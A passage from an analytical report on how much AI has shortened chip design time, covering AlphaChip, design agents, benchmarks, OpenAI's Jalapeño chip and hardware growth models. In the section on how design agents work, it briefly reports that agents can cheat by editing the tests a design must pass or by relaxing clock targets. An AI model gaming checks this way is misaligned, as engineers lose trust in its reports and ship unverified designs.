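AlphaChip could still be useful inside Google, because the public designs are not TPU blocks and Google may have improved its internal version. Patrick Madden, a computer scientist who doubted the claims, told Communications of the ACM that Google could settle the matter by running the public tests itself.

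### Placement research in 2026

Researchers have since worked on the weaknesses that the dispute exposed. Markov had criticised AlphaChip for placing macros one by one and never moving them afterwards. *Coarse-to-Fine Macro Placement via Evolutionary Search and Critical Macro Tuning*, a September 2026 paper, describes learned placers that repeatedly improve an existing layout. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) criticises AlphaChip for learning too little from each trial and favours learning the score itself from experts' layouts.

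AI layout tools still have to optimise a proxy for quality. *DiversePlace* (2026) points out that the final quality of a layout is unknown while the network trains. It therefore keeps several different good layouts, so that one that looks slightly worse at first can still be chosen if it proves best after routing.

*See it to Place it* (2026) uses a Gemini model that can interpret images to guide an older learned placer. The test designs for that placer were Ariane and designs from a 2004 benchmark suite and a 2005 contest. They allow a useful comparison with earlier research, but they have at most hundreds of thousands of standard cells, while a TPU block has millions.

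### Checks for a single-step claim

The AlphaChip dispute suggests five checks.

1. Every method should get the same computing budget, including training. Google's pre-training took 20 machines 48 hours, or 960 machine-hours, while each new block took at most 96. Spread over the five blocks in the 2021 paper, pre-training triples the cost per block. Spread over 25 blocks, it adds 40%.
2. The comparison should include the best existing tools, used as their makers intended. Markov objected that Google had run RePlAce on clusters of cells, although its makers designed it for individual ones. In the BlackParrot test it beat AlphaChip on wire length.
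3. The results should be measurements of the finished layout from several runs, because both the proxy cost and a single lucky run can mislead.
4. Some of the results should come from manufactured chips. Google used 10 AlphaChip layouts in its TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in Trillium. This proves that the layouts work, but Google made only one version of each chip, so nobody can compare it with the same chip laid out by another tool.
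5. The claim should state whether the gain is in time or quality. In Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, the measured gain over human layouts is in wire length, and it rose from 3.2% in the v5e to 6.2% in Trillium. The announcement also credits AlphaChip with accelerating the design cycle, but gives no project durations.

The last check matters most for Vinge's hypothesis, because a firm may use the weeks a faster tool saves to improve the chip instead of taping out earlier.

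### AlphaEvolve, DSO.ai and architecture search

In May 2025 Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, a system in which Gemini models write many variants of a program and automatic tests select the best. AlphaEvolve rewrote the code for an arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix-multiplication unit to remove unnecessary bits, which reduced the circuit's area and power use. TPU engineers confirmed that the circuit still worked correctly, and Google planned to use it in a coming TPU.

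The change was small, and Google published no figure for the saving. Google acknowledged in its AlphaEvolve paper that the software that later translates the code into gates had found the same improvement independently, so AlphaEvolve probably added nothing to the finished chip. It did find the improvement earlier in the design process, in code that engineers had already optimised heavily.

There is better evidence that commercial optimisers improve products, though most of it comes from the companies that sell them. Synopsys's DSO.ai uses reinforcement learning to search the many settings of ordinary layout software. In a Synopsys announcement of February 2023, the memory maker SK hynix reported that DSO.ai had reduced cell area by 15% and chip size by 5% on a recent project, which lets slightly more chips fit on each wafer. But these figures measure the quality of the design rather than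 the speed of designing it, and Synopsys chose which customer to quote. SK hynix did not say how much computing the search used or how hard its engineers had tried to shrink the chip without it.

Cadence's placer, unlike DSO.ai, has been measured independently, but it is probably not an AI tool. On the 7-nanometre academic version of Ariane, its 2021 release produced wires 4% shorter than its 2019 release did, so an AI tool that beats one release of conventional software may not beat a later one.

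*Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (Sankaralingam, 2026) makes a bolder claim about an earlier step, arguing that language models can shorten the architecture stage from ten months or more to less than ten weeks. Sankaralingam, who works at Nvidia, gave a model design problems from published papers with the solutions removed. In 165 runs, it proposed a workable mechanism 95% of the time and rediscovered the published one 32% of the time. These results are impressive and suggest that ideas may soon be easy to generate. But they measure how often a model finds an idea, not how soon a team settles on an architecture it can build. The published papers also supplied the problems, and Sankaralingam himself considers identifying a problem the scarcer skill.

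### How much of design time placement takes

No chip firm has published the share of design time that macro placement takes, and Google's statements about how long it takes humans vary from days to months. The human experts in the San Diego tests needed less than 12 hours per design. The months in Google's account therefore probably include many rounds of evaluation and design changes. A faster placer would remove only part of that work.

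If placement delays a project by three months, it accounts for 8–17% of an 18–36 month design time. This is close to an upper limit, because engineers can place many blocks at the same time while colleagues continue with verification. If it delays the project by only a week, the share is about 1% or less.

Placement also takes up a small share of the labour. Mirhoseini and colleagues expected their method to save thousands of hours of human effort per chip generation. Even 10,000 hours is only about five engineer-years, while a team of 300 working for two years puts in 600. On those figures, a tool that did placement instantly would save less than 1% of the work.

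## Judging AI agents that carry out whole chip projects

An AI agent could save much more time than a placement tool because it can work on nearly every stage before tape-out. Such an agent is a language model that runs the design software, reads the results and decides what to try next. By December 2026, agents had designed small processors with little or no human help, and engineers at OpenAI and AMD had used AI models to improve circuits in large commercial chips.

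### How a design agent works

An agent starts from a specification, which may be a paragraph or hundreds of pages, and works roughly as follows.

1. It divides the design into blocks and decides what each block should do.
2. It writes RTL for a block, along with tests.
3. It runs a simulator. If a test fails, it traces the fault through the recorded signals and changes the code.
4. When the blocks work together, it runs the software that turns the code into gates and lays them out.
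5. It reads the reports on timing, area and power. If a signal arrives too late, it may split a long calculation over two clock cycles, which means going back to the simulator.
6. It stops when the design passes all the checks, or when it runs out of time or money.

*A3D* (2026), a paper about agents that design accelerators, divides this work among specialist agents. For example, one analyses the program that the chip is meant to speed up, and another rewrites it in a form that design software can turn into circuits. A separate verifier agent checks each specialist's work and sends it back until it is right. The paper's reasons for this supervision are that language models invent facts, skip work, and get less reliable as their input grows longer.

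But a verifier can easily share the specialist's mistake. Wang gives the example of an instruction to "preserve throughput", which could mean one transfer in every clock cycle or only a certain average rate. An agent may pick the wrong meaning and write tests that confirm it, and a second agent with similar training may agree. Agents can also cheat by changing the tests a design has to pass, or by relaxing the clock to meet a timing target. Wang would therefore keep the official checks where the agent can't edit them, and treat any change to them as a change in the specification.

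Agents mainly save the time that people spend thinking between runs of the software. Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, the three main EDA companies, all sell agents now, but these agents still depend on older tools (Downing, 2026, *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026*). According to Uko (2026), in *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design*, the specialised model that the two companies are building will operate Synopsys's software, so it will depend on older tools too.

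The running time of those tools limits the gain. Evaluating the layout of one block can take 72 hours. If an engineer then needs two days to study the result and revise the design, each round takes five days. An agent that revised it instantly would cut each round to three days, and a smarter agent couldn't shorten it further. An agent could try many versions in parallel, but only if the firm had enough computers and software licences. Without them, Wang points out, versions pile up in the queue, and the number of finished changes may fall.

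### Benchmarks from single modules to whole flows

The first widely used test was VerilogEval, which Nvidia researchers released in 2023. It has 156 short exercises in Verilog, a language for writing RTL. In each exercise, a model writes a single module, and a simulator compares its behaviour with that of a correct one. GPT-4 solved about 43% of them at the first attempt. By the end of 2024 a group of cooperating agents had solved more than 95%, so the test is now of historical interest.

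Nvidia followed it in 2025 with CVDP, a set of 783 problems written by experienced hardware engineers. It covers debugging and verification as well as design, and some problems require an agent to work through a set of files. When CVDP came out, the best model solved 34% of the code-writing problems on the first attempt. That result is a baseline for measuring progress, but it is a poor guide to late 2026 because several generations of much stronger models have appeared since.

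Newer benchmarks come closer to engineers' daily work. In HWE-Bench, agents repair bugs in whole repositories of hardware code. CLOSER-Bench gives them a fixed budget and covers the design process from specification through RTL to layout. *PDAGENT-BENCH* (2026) concentrates on layout, with 353 tasks. Its June 2026 evaluation of 11 leading models found a substantial gap between the models' understanding of layout concepts and their results with the actual tools.

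| Benchmark | What the AI does | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| VerilogEval | Writes one small module | Large designs, debugging, layout |
| CVDP | Writes, checks and repairs code | Layout |
| HWE-Bench | Repairs bugs in a code repository | New designs, layout |
| *PDAGENT-BENCH* | Does layout tasks with design tools | Architecture, writing RTL |
| CLOSER-Bench | Works from specification to layout within a budget | Manufacture, years of maintenance |

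All five set the task in advance, while engineers on real projects often work it out as they go. At the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, OpenAI's engineers said that Jalapeño's specification was incomplete at the start and converged during the design work. Another limitation is that a benchmark score measures how often an agent succeeds, not how much time it saves. An agent that repairs 80% of bugs may save little time if engineers have to check every repair to find the bad 20%.

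### Processors that AI has designed

In 2023 researchers at New York University used GPT-4 to design QTcore-A1, a tiny 8-bit processor, and sent it for manufacture at 130 nanometres. GPT-4 wrote all the hardware code, but an engineer guided it through conversation. The same year, a group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences described Enlightenment-1, a 32-bit processor that software had designed in less than five hours. The chip, made at 65 nanometres, ran Linux at about the speed of an Intel 486, a design from 1989. The software worked out the logic from examples of correct inputs and outputs, without a language model.

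Mohammed (2025), in *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification*, used an agent to design two simple processors, with engineers helping mainly to debug the designs and translate them into logic gates. Each processor took about a million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), which would cost very little. One processor ran on a reprogrammable chip, while the other got only as far as a gate-level design.

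Design Conductor, the agent that the start-up Verkor presented in 2026, went much further without help. It took 12 hours to turn a 219-word list of requirements into the finished layout of VerCore, a 32-bit processor that would run at 1.48 GHz. Verkor compared the processor's performance to that of a low-end laptop processor from 2011. Nobody can manufacture this layout, because Design Conductor used an academic model of a 7-nanometre process that no factory offers.

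| Processor | Who designed it | Complexity | Process | Manufacture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QTcore-A1 | GPT-4, with an engineer steering | 8-bit, tiny | 130 nm | Sent to the factory |
| Enlightenment-1 | Software without a language model | 32-bit, runs Linux | 65 nm | Yes |
| Mohammed's first | An agent, with engineers helping | Simple teaching design | Reprogrammable chip | No |
| Mohammed's second | An agent, with engineers helping | Simple 32-bit | Gates only | No |
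| VerCore | An agent alone | 32-bit, 1.48 GHz | Academic 7 nm model | No |

The usual range for a leading-edge chip starts at 18 months, which is about 1,100 times as long as 12 hours. But that ratio compares a small processor core with a complete commercial chip, which may contain hundreds of cores along with memory, networking and power management. Small cores are also common student projects with many published examples, so a language model was probably trained on a lot of similar code. Still, VerCore shows that an agent can complete every step from requirements to layout by itself, which no AI system could do a few years earlier.

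In November 2026 OpenAI published *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, which describes a core that its models designed from a specification to test their end-to-end ability. However, only projects in which AI worked alongside human engineers can show how it affects the schedule of a large chip.

### When Jalapeño's clock started

Jalapeño is OpenAI's first chip for inference, the running of trained AI models. OpenAI designed the architecture, and Broadcom, which develops custom chips for several technology companies, turned it into a design that could be manufactured. OpenAI (2026) announced the chip in June and said the two companies had gone from "initial design to manufacturing tape-out in just nine months". It believed this was the fastest development of any advanced high-performance custom chip.

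"Initial design" could mean several things. In their Hot Chips talk, covered in ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), OpenAI's engineers counted about nine months from the first RTL to tape-out, and dated the architecture concept to before that, in late 2024. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, date the start of design work to the middle of 2024 and the tape-out to November 2025, and count about 16 months from the first hiring. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave an even earlier start. The Independent reported him as saying in October 2025 that work with Broadcom on the chip had begun about 18 months before.

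The starting point matters because estimates of the normal time usually include the architecture stage. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom built Jalapeño inference processor* gives 18–24 months to design a custom chip from scratch. HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* gives two to three years from concept to tape-out on a leading-edge process. The table compares each possible start with a 24-month project, the only length within both ranges.

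| Start of the clock | Months to the November 2025 tape-out | Saving against 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Work with Broadcom begins, about April 2024 | 19 | 21% |
| First hiring, mid-2024 | 16 | 33% |
| Architecture concept, late 2024 | About 12 | About 50% |
| First RTL, about February 2025 | 9 | 63%, but not like for like |

The 16-month figure is the best measure of design time, because a team already working on a chip has clearly started the project, whereas the earliest months with Broadcom may have gone into negotiation. Sixteen months is still very fast for such a chip. Jalapeño's main piece of silicon is about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and TSMC makes it with a 3-nanometre process. Google's first TPU took about as long, including manufacture, but was a far simpler chip.

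### What AI did for Jalapeño, and what else helped

The clearest example of OpenAI's engineers using AI is their work on arithmetic circuits. According to 凤凰网's *AI开始优化芯片“大脑”* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's November publication, they began with GPT-4o in early 2025. For one multiplier, the model found a design that was about 15% smaller and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. OpenAI estimates that such changes reduced the standard-cell area of the chip's vector unit by about 13% and that of its matrix unit by about 10%, and tests on the manufactured chips confirmed the improvements. Shan and colleagues had earlier reported a smaller reduction of 8% for the vector unit, possibly because their figure also counted parts other than standard cells.

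These are good results for engineers who wanted more computing power in the same space, but they are not time savings. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, did estimate the time saved, saying in Business Insider's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations* that the models had saved weeks. Experts found that they would have expected to make many of the improvements anyway, but about twenty of them would have taken people another month. *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* (2026), a blog post about the same interview, adds that the models started from components that engineers had already optimised and used a great deal of computing power to search for better versions.

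If the models saved a month, the project would have taken 17 months without them, so they shortened it by about 6%. That may underestimate AI's contribution. In August, OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) credited AI with a wider role, including shortening rounds of design, measurement and verification. At Hot Chips, the engineers said they could make major changes up to the day they froze the RTL. But OpenAI did not say how much time this saved, and the engineers had also used XLS, a conventional software toolkit that would have sped up the work even without AI because it lets people describe circuits more briefly than in ordinary RTL.

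Broadcom's experience may also explain the short schedule. Tom's Hardware notes that Broadcom reuses much of its logic across custom chips for different customers, which helps it deliver new ones faster than other companies. OpenAI calls Jalapeño a "blank-slate design". That may be accurate for the architecture, but a chip with a new architecture can still connect to other hardware through circuits that Broadcom has built many times. The June announcement gives no figure for how much of the chip was new.

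OpenAI also hired experienced people, including Richard Ho, who leads its hardware programme and had worked on Google's TPUs. Shan and colleagues took the schedule as proof that AI accelerates chip design, but in the same passage they also credited heavy spending, pragmatic decisions and an exceptional team. The public record isn't enough to separate these causes, because OpenAI designed the chip only once.

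### After the tape-out

OpenAI evidently finished Jalapeño early without settling for a poor chip. By June, engineering samples were running AI models in the lab at the planned clock speed and power. In OpenAI's August tests, the chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak throughput as Nvidia's Blackwell systems. Shan and colleagues watched some of these tests in the lab, but pointed out that OpenAI had supplied the numbers and that the tests were easier than real use by AI agents. They thought Nvidia's newer Rubin was a fairer comparison, and Jalapeño did well even against that.

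In August, however, OpenAI was still qualifying the chip for production and planned to begin deployment by the end of the year. It expected only a limited number of systems in 2026 and more in 2027, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). Shan and colleagues expected most of the output at the end of 2027. They also reported that a second version of the chip, with about 25% better performance per watt, was already in the factory.

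If the production chips use that second version, there was a second tape-out after the one in November 2025. It must have come between early 2026, when the first chips were back, and August, or about 19–25 months after the project began. Comparing this with the usual 18–24 months would be unfair, because that range is for a first tape-out. But the time to the second tape-out is more relevant to a feedback loop.

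The full hardware cycle looks more ordinary than the nine months. It runs about 30 months from mid-2024 to a first deployment planned for the end of 2026, and about 42 months to volume output at the end of 2027. Thirteen of those months fall between the first tape-out and the planned start of deployment, longer than RTL to tape-out took. Nvidia finished Rubin's tape-out only a month before OpenAI finished Jalapeño's, but by August Nvidia was shipping Rubin systems to customers while OpenAI had samples. Production experience can evidently save as many months as a fast design.

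### AMD's circuits and the EDA companies' claims

AMD provides the closest thing to a customer's result. OpenAI's models rewrote the RTL for some of the blocks in AMD's flagship graphics chips that engineers have refined over many generations. 凤凰网 reports improvements of up to 14% in combined measures of power, performance and area. OpenAI says the work took less than five months and normally takes about a year, which would make it at least 2.4 times as fast. AMD has included some of the changes in a chip it recently sent for manufacture and has saved others for later versions. AMD also confirmed smaller gains, below 10%, in blocks of its next flagship processor.

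AMD's decision to manufacture the changes makes this stronger evidence than a demonstration, because a mistake could force a respin. But the year in the comparison is the usual time for such progress, not the time a second team took on the same blocks without AI. The result is also about optimising existing circuits, which is only part of designing a new chip.

The EDA companies' claims cover other tasks. Cadence says its ChipStack agent makes engineers up to 10 times as productive at work such as writing RTL and tests. Synopsys reports that its agents get to validated RTL up to 50 times faster in one selected workflow. Siemens offers agents that plan, run and debug verification in its Questa One software. Cognichip, a start-up that emerged in 2025, aims to halve the time needed to develop a chip and cut the cost by three-quarters.

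| Claim | Task | Comparison | Where the task ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synopsys: up to 50 times faster | A selected RTL workflow | The same work without the agents | Validated RTL, before layout |
| Cadence: up to 10 times as productive | Selected tasks in writing and testing RTL | Engineers without the agent | Before layout |
| OpenAI and AMD: a year's progress in under five months | Improving existing blocks | The usual pace of such work | Some changes sent for manufacture |
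| OpenAI and Broadcom: nine months | A new chip, from first RTL | Typical custom-chip projects | First tape-out |
| Cognichip: half the time | A whole chip | Typical projects | A goal, so no result yet |

The multiples are a poor basis for ranking these claims, because "up to" describes the best case and higher productivity does not necessarily mean a project finishes sooner. Wang also warns against multiplying them together. A firm that bought from both Synopsys and Cadence would not get a 500-fold gain, because the two claims partly concern the same work.

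None of the figures in the table comes from a controlled comparison, in which similar teams do the same work with and without AI. Wang mentions such a trial in software. In early 2025 the research group METR gave experienced programmers a set of tasks and decided at random whether they could use AI tools on each one. The programmers took 19% longer with the tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. Those tools are long out of date, so the slowdown has little bearing on today's agents. But the programmers' misjudgement is a good reason to be careful with estimates such as Brockman's month or OpenAI's year, since the people who made them had no second project to compare with.

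### Why a 50-fold gain on one task is small on a chip

If a task takes up a share *p* of the schedule and becomes *s* times as fast, the project takes

1 − *p* + *p*/*s*

of its former time, provided nothing else changes. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. The table shows how much of the schedule each speed-up saves.

| Share of the schedule | Task 2 times as fast | Task 10 times as fast | Task 50 times as fast |
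|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 9% | 9.8% |
| 25% | 12.5% | 22.5% | 24.5% |
| 50% | 25% | 45% | 49% |

Speeding up one task 50-fold instead of 10-fold hardly shortens the project further, because the task already takes little time at 10-fold and the other tasks take as long as before. Even eliminating a task that takes up a quarter of the project would save only a quarter of the time. For the whole design to become 50 times as fast, every stage would have to speed up that much, and a 24-month project would then finish in about two weeks.

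The share *p* must count only the time by which the task delays the project. An agent that writes a block in an hour instead of a month saves the project no time if another block still takes three months. Errors can also offset the gain. If writing RTL takes 10% of the schedule and an agent makes it 50 times as fast, the schedule shrinks by 9.8%. But if verification takes half of the original schedule and runs 20% longer because of faults in the agent's code, the project takes slightly longer than before.

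Agents could save the most time in verification, which takes roughly half of a project. Doubling the speed of verification would shorten the project by a quarter, while even instant RTL writing would shorten it by only 10% if that is its share of the schedule. However, verification includes running simulations, which agents speed up only indirectly, for example by choosing better tests.

### How much design time AI has saved

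The evidence supports a reduction in design time of roughly 5–35% for a large, advanced chip. This would save about five weeks to eight months on a 24-month project, making design 1.05 to 1.5 times as fast.

The low end comes from Brockman's estimate that the models saved about a month on Jalapeño. The high end comes from crediting AI with the entire difference between Jalapeño's 16 months and a typical 24. This is too high, because Broadcom's reused circuits, the experienced team and the money surely account for some of it. Doubling the speed of verification would give 25%, within the range, but no chip firm has shown that its agents do this on a whole project.

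The 50% reduction that Roach reported for Jalapeño is possible but not established. Reaching that figure requires either measuring from the architecture concept or later and attributing all the time saved to AI, or comparing the 16 months with a project that took nearly three years.

For chips that taped out by the end of 2025, the true figure is probably in the lower half of the range. Jalapeño's engineers started with GPT-4o, which was far weaker than the models of late 2026, and used it mainly to improve circuits. The AMD work suggests that newer models save more time, at least on optimisation. Large projects that have used such models from the start have had little time to reach tape-out, so the range could soon be out of date. OpenAI's second-generation chip, which was well into development in August 2026, may be among the first to show whether the saving has grown.

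## Calculating how much faster design speeds up hardware progress

Doubling the speed of chip design less than doubles the pace of hardware progress, because finished designs still have to be manufactured and part of each improvement comes from better factories. In a realistic example, chips that used to get 32% faster each year would get 40–49% faster. AI has probably cut the design time of large chips by only 5–35% so far, so its effect has been smaller.

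### Design time in a 30-month cycle

Suppose a firm takes 30 months to get from the start of a project to working chips in use. Design takes 18 of them, and fabrication, testing and the ramp-up to volume take 12. That split is plausible, since 13 months separate Jalapeño's first tape-out from its planned deployment. Each generation doubles performance, and the next project starts when the last one's chips come into use. Every year performance then grows by a factor of

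2^(12/*C*),

where *C* is the length of the cycle in months. For a 30-month cycle the factor is 1.32, or growth of 32% a year.

Amdahl's law applies to the whole cycle as it does to a single design project. Design takes 60% of this cycle. If design becomes *s* times as fast, the cycle takes 12 + 18/*s* months.

| Design speed | Design time | Hardware cycle | Growth a year | Doublings per year, relative to before |
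|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 18 months | 30 months | 32% | 1 |
| Twice as fast | 9 months | 21 months | 49% | 1.43 |
| Six times as fast | 3 months | 15 months | 74% | 2 |
| Instant | 0 | 12 months | 100% | 2.5 |

To double the pace of progress, the firm would have to design chips six times as fast. The 5–35% reduction in design time that AI may have achieved so far gives growth of 33–42%.

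These results depend heavily on when the next project starts. In practice, firms begin the next design while the factory is still making the last chip. A team that moves on at tape-out releases a chip every 18 months instead of every 30, because manufacturing delays each chip by a year but doesn't affect how often chips are released. Halving design time would then double the pace of progress, provided each chip still doubled performance. But the generation time, on which Ord bases his limit, would still be 21 months.

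### When new process nodes keep their own schedule

Each chip would probably no longer double performance, because a team that finishes early may have no smaller transistors to use. Suppose half of each doubling, on a logarithmic scale, comes from new process nodes. The node and the design then each multiply performance by √2, or about 1.41.

New nodes then add 0.2 doublings a year however fast the designers work. Halving design time raises the designers' contribution from 0.2 to 0.286 doublings a year, for a total of 0.486. That is growth of 40% a year instead of 49%. Instant design would give 62% instead of 100%.

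Overlapping projects don't remove this limit. If a new chip is released every 18 months and half of each doubling comes from new nodes, halving design time makes progress 1.5 times as fast rather than twice as fast.

### Why chips spend months in the factory

A factory takes 1 to 1.5 days on average to make each layer of a chip, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times*. An advanced wafer may go through the printing step 80 or more times, according to IEEE's *Semiconductor device manufacture*. At that rate, 80 layers would take 80–120 days, or 11–17 weeks, which is within the reported range of 8–20 weeks. Assembly and final testing can add four to eight weeks, according to ECIA, an electronic components trade association.

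Better tools have not shortened the time it takes to manufacture chips. Robert Leachman, an engineer at Berkeley who studies chip factories, told Semiconductor Engineering that the complexity of manufacturing processes had grown faster than the productivity of the tools, so "it takes much longer to make chips".

Yet the delay isn't mainly a matter of physics. Wafers spend most of their time in the factory waiting in queues, as EmbeddedRelated explains. In the simplest model of a queue, the average wait is proportional to

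*u*/(1 − *u*),

where *u* is the share of time that a machine is busy. The result is 4 at 80%, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. A factory that ran at 80% instead of 90% would more than halve the waiting, but it would also make 11% fewer chips with equipment that cost billions of dollars. Owners usually prefer the chips. During the shortage of 2021 they ran their factories fuller, according to Yinug, in *Chipmakers Are Ramping Up Production to Address Semiconductor Shortage*.

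AI might shorten the wait at chip factories by more than its direct effect suggests. Wang cites an industry analysis in which AI raised the throughput of some factory equipment by 3–5%. In the queue model, 5% more capacity at a factory running at 95% would halve the wait if the owner took on no extra work. With AI chips in short supply, the owner would almost certainly take on more. Wang adds that a faster machine doesn't bring forward a chip's delivery date if the chip is waiting for a different machine.

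So fabrication time is partly a choice, and a customer who cared more about speed than cost could pay to shorten it. If the test wafers and the production wafers each took eight weeks instead of sixteen, the 21-month cycle would fall to a little over 17 months. Growth would rise from 49% to about 62% a year, ignoring the limit from process nodes. But eighty printing steps, with etching and cleaning between them, would still take weeks even if the factory had no other wafers to process.

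### The years behind a process node

A new kind of transistor typically takes around ten years to get from a laboratory prototype to general manufacturing, according to *Intelligent Computing* (2022), a survey of the field. New ways of printing chips can take longer. Researchers began work on extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints with light at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, in the 1980s, and chipmakers first used it in volume production around 2019.

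Nodes reach customers more often than that because manufacturers develop several at once. TSMC started volume production at 5 nanometres in 2020, at 3 nanometres at the end of 2022 and at 2 nanometres at the end of 2025. These intervals, of two and a half to three years, are close to the 30 months in the example.

Process engineers learn largely by making wafers and measuring them. Intel took forty months to get from the early design kit for 18A to the first products. A complete pass through the factory takes 8–20 weeks, so there was time for only about 9 to 22 passes in succession. Engineers also run many experiments in parallel and test a few layers at a time, so they learn more than they would from those passes alone. But an experiment that depends on an earlier result has to wait for it.

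Firms also have to build the factory, which takes 18–24 months on average according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Increasing Chip Production* (2022). They can start building before the process is ready, just as they can start a data centre before its chips arrive, so construction time doesn't simply add to the cycle. But after a sudden breakthrough in design, the new chips would still have to be made in factories planned years earlier.

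### How fast AI chips are improving

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the most useful current figures. They show how much the answer depends on what one measures.

| Measure | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Memory capacity and bandwidth, to 2023 | 19% | 4 years |
| Arithmetic speed of a chip, with 16-bit numbers | 36% | 2.3 years |
| Energy efficiency of leading chips, to 2024 | 40% | 2 years |
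| Performance per dollar, since 2023 | 49% | 1.7 years |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold in a quarter, since 2024 | 150% | 9 months |

The memory figure comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), the speed of single chips from Epoch AI's hardware data, and energy efficiency from *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). The last row, from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), mostly reflects how many chips people buy, so we can't use it to tell whether the chips themselves are improving faster.

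Performance per dollar grows at 49% a year, which matches the rate in the example after design time has halved, but only by coincidence. Epoch AI divides the computing power of all the chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid, so prices affect the result as much as engineering does. Growth was also uneven. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Someone who looked only at the second period could mistake the arrival of one new generation of chips for an acceleration.

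Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for the 49% figure is 36% to 66%. If design time halved and half the gains came from process nodes, the figure would rise to about 62% by the example's arithmetic, which is still inside the interval. Three years of price data therefore couldn't reveal even a halving of design time. A longer series or direct measurement of design times might reveal it.

### Design's share of past gains

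The assumption that nodes supply half the gains needs checking, because published estimates of their share range from about an eighth to more than nine tenths. The low estimate comes from *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023), a talk in which Nvidia's chief scientist divided a thousandfold rise in the speed of Nvidia's AI chips over ten years into four factors.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share on a logarithmic scale |
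|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers, from 32 bits down to 8 | 16 | 40% |
| Instructions that each do more arithmetic | 12.5 | 37% |
| Better manufacturing processes | 2.5 | 13% |
| Skipping multiplications by zero | 2 | 10% |
| Total | 1,000 | 100% |

Shorter numbers help so much because multiplication combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so halving the length cuts the energy to about a quarter. Larger instructions help because fetching and decoding an instruction takes about 30 picojoules, while a single multiply-and-add uses only 1.5. Nvidia introduced an instruction that multiplies two small matrices, doing 128 operations with 110 picojoules, which spreads the 30 picojoules of overhead over far more arithmetic.

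Dally's talk in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026) extended the count to 5,000-fold over twelve years. Manufacturing contributed only threefold, which is again 13% of the gain on a log scale. One of the new factors was a doubling from putting two pieces of silicon in one package. Dally said Nvidia had "kind of cheated a little bit" with that step.

His method probably understates manufacturing's contribution, because he counts only the improvement in performance per watt. The K20X, the chip at the start of his ten-year period, had 7.1 billion transistors and ran at 732 MHz. The H100, at the end, has 80 billion and runs its matrix arithmetic at about 1.8 GHz. Eleven times as many transistors, each switching 2.5 times as often, could do about 28 times as much work with no improvement in design. On a logarithmic scale, that is 48% of a thousandfold gain. But this figure overstates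 manufacturing's share, since the H100 is a larger chip that uses about three times the power, and designers contributed to the higher clock rate. For AI chips, manufacturing's share is probably between 13% and 48%.

*The Accelerator Wall*, a 2019 study by Fuchs and Wentzlaff, is at the other extreme. It uses datasheets from more than 2,600 processors to model the gains that better and more numerous transistors should deliver by themselves. Dividing a chip's actual gain by the predicted gain gives the part due to design. Bitcoin-mining chips improved 510-fold per unit of area, and transistors accounted for 307-fold, or 92% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Graphics frame rates rose 13- to 16-fold, but the part due to design rose only 1.0- to 1.6-fold. The best video decoders made slightly worse use of their transistors than the oldest one did.

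Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. A Bitcoin miner has to compute one fixed function exactly, so its designers can't use less precise numbers. Neural networks tolerate rough arithmetic, and Nvidia's chips were not yet built for them in 2012, so designers had a lot to improve. Fuchs and Wentzlaff themselves found design gains of up to sixfold within a few years for neural networks on reprogrammable chips, and expected these gains to level off as the field matured.

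The table applies three of these shares to the 30-month example, in which growth starts at 32% a year.

| Share of gains from manufacturing | Design time 35% shorter | Design time halved | Instant design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% (Dally) | 41% | 46% | 89% |
| 50% (close to the transistor count above) | 37% | 40% | 62% |
| 92% (Bitcoin chips) | 33% | 33% | 36% |

For AI chips the first two rows are the relevant ones, so halving design time would raise growth to 40–46% a year.

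Design's past share of hardware progress may be a poor guide to the next decade, because some of the design gains can't be repeated. Nvidia has gone from 32-bit numbers to 4-bit ones, which leaves few further halvings. Dally believes clever coding can go well below four bits, even below one, but he concedes that the easy steps are over. If design gains run out, manufacturing will account for a larger share of progress and faster design will matter less.

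By Dally's count, hardware improved a thousandfold in ten years without any help from AI agents. That is a doubling every year, the same rate that instant design gives in the example. Chen and colleagues set the same thousandfold gain in ten years as a goal for the efficiency of AI training and inference, and would count improvements to the AI models towards it. A future decade of annual doublings would therefore be evidence of acceleration if the length of the numbers were held fixed, where the trend is 36% a year, but not if the measure included gains from shorter numbers.

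### Wang's scenarios to 2031

Wang makes a similar calculation with more stages. He divides a custom-chip project into five parts, assumes a share of the time and a speed-up for each, and adds 3% for managing evidence that the design is correct. The scenarios apply to roughly 2027–2031. He stresses that he made up the inputs to show how the result depends on them, and that they are not forecasts.

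| Stage | Share of project | Conservative | Central | Stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification and RTL | 15% | 2 times as fast | 4 | 8 |
| Verification and debugging | 35% | 1.3 | 2 | 4 |
| Integration and physical checks | 20% | 1.05 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
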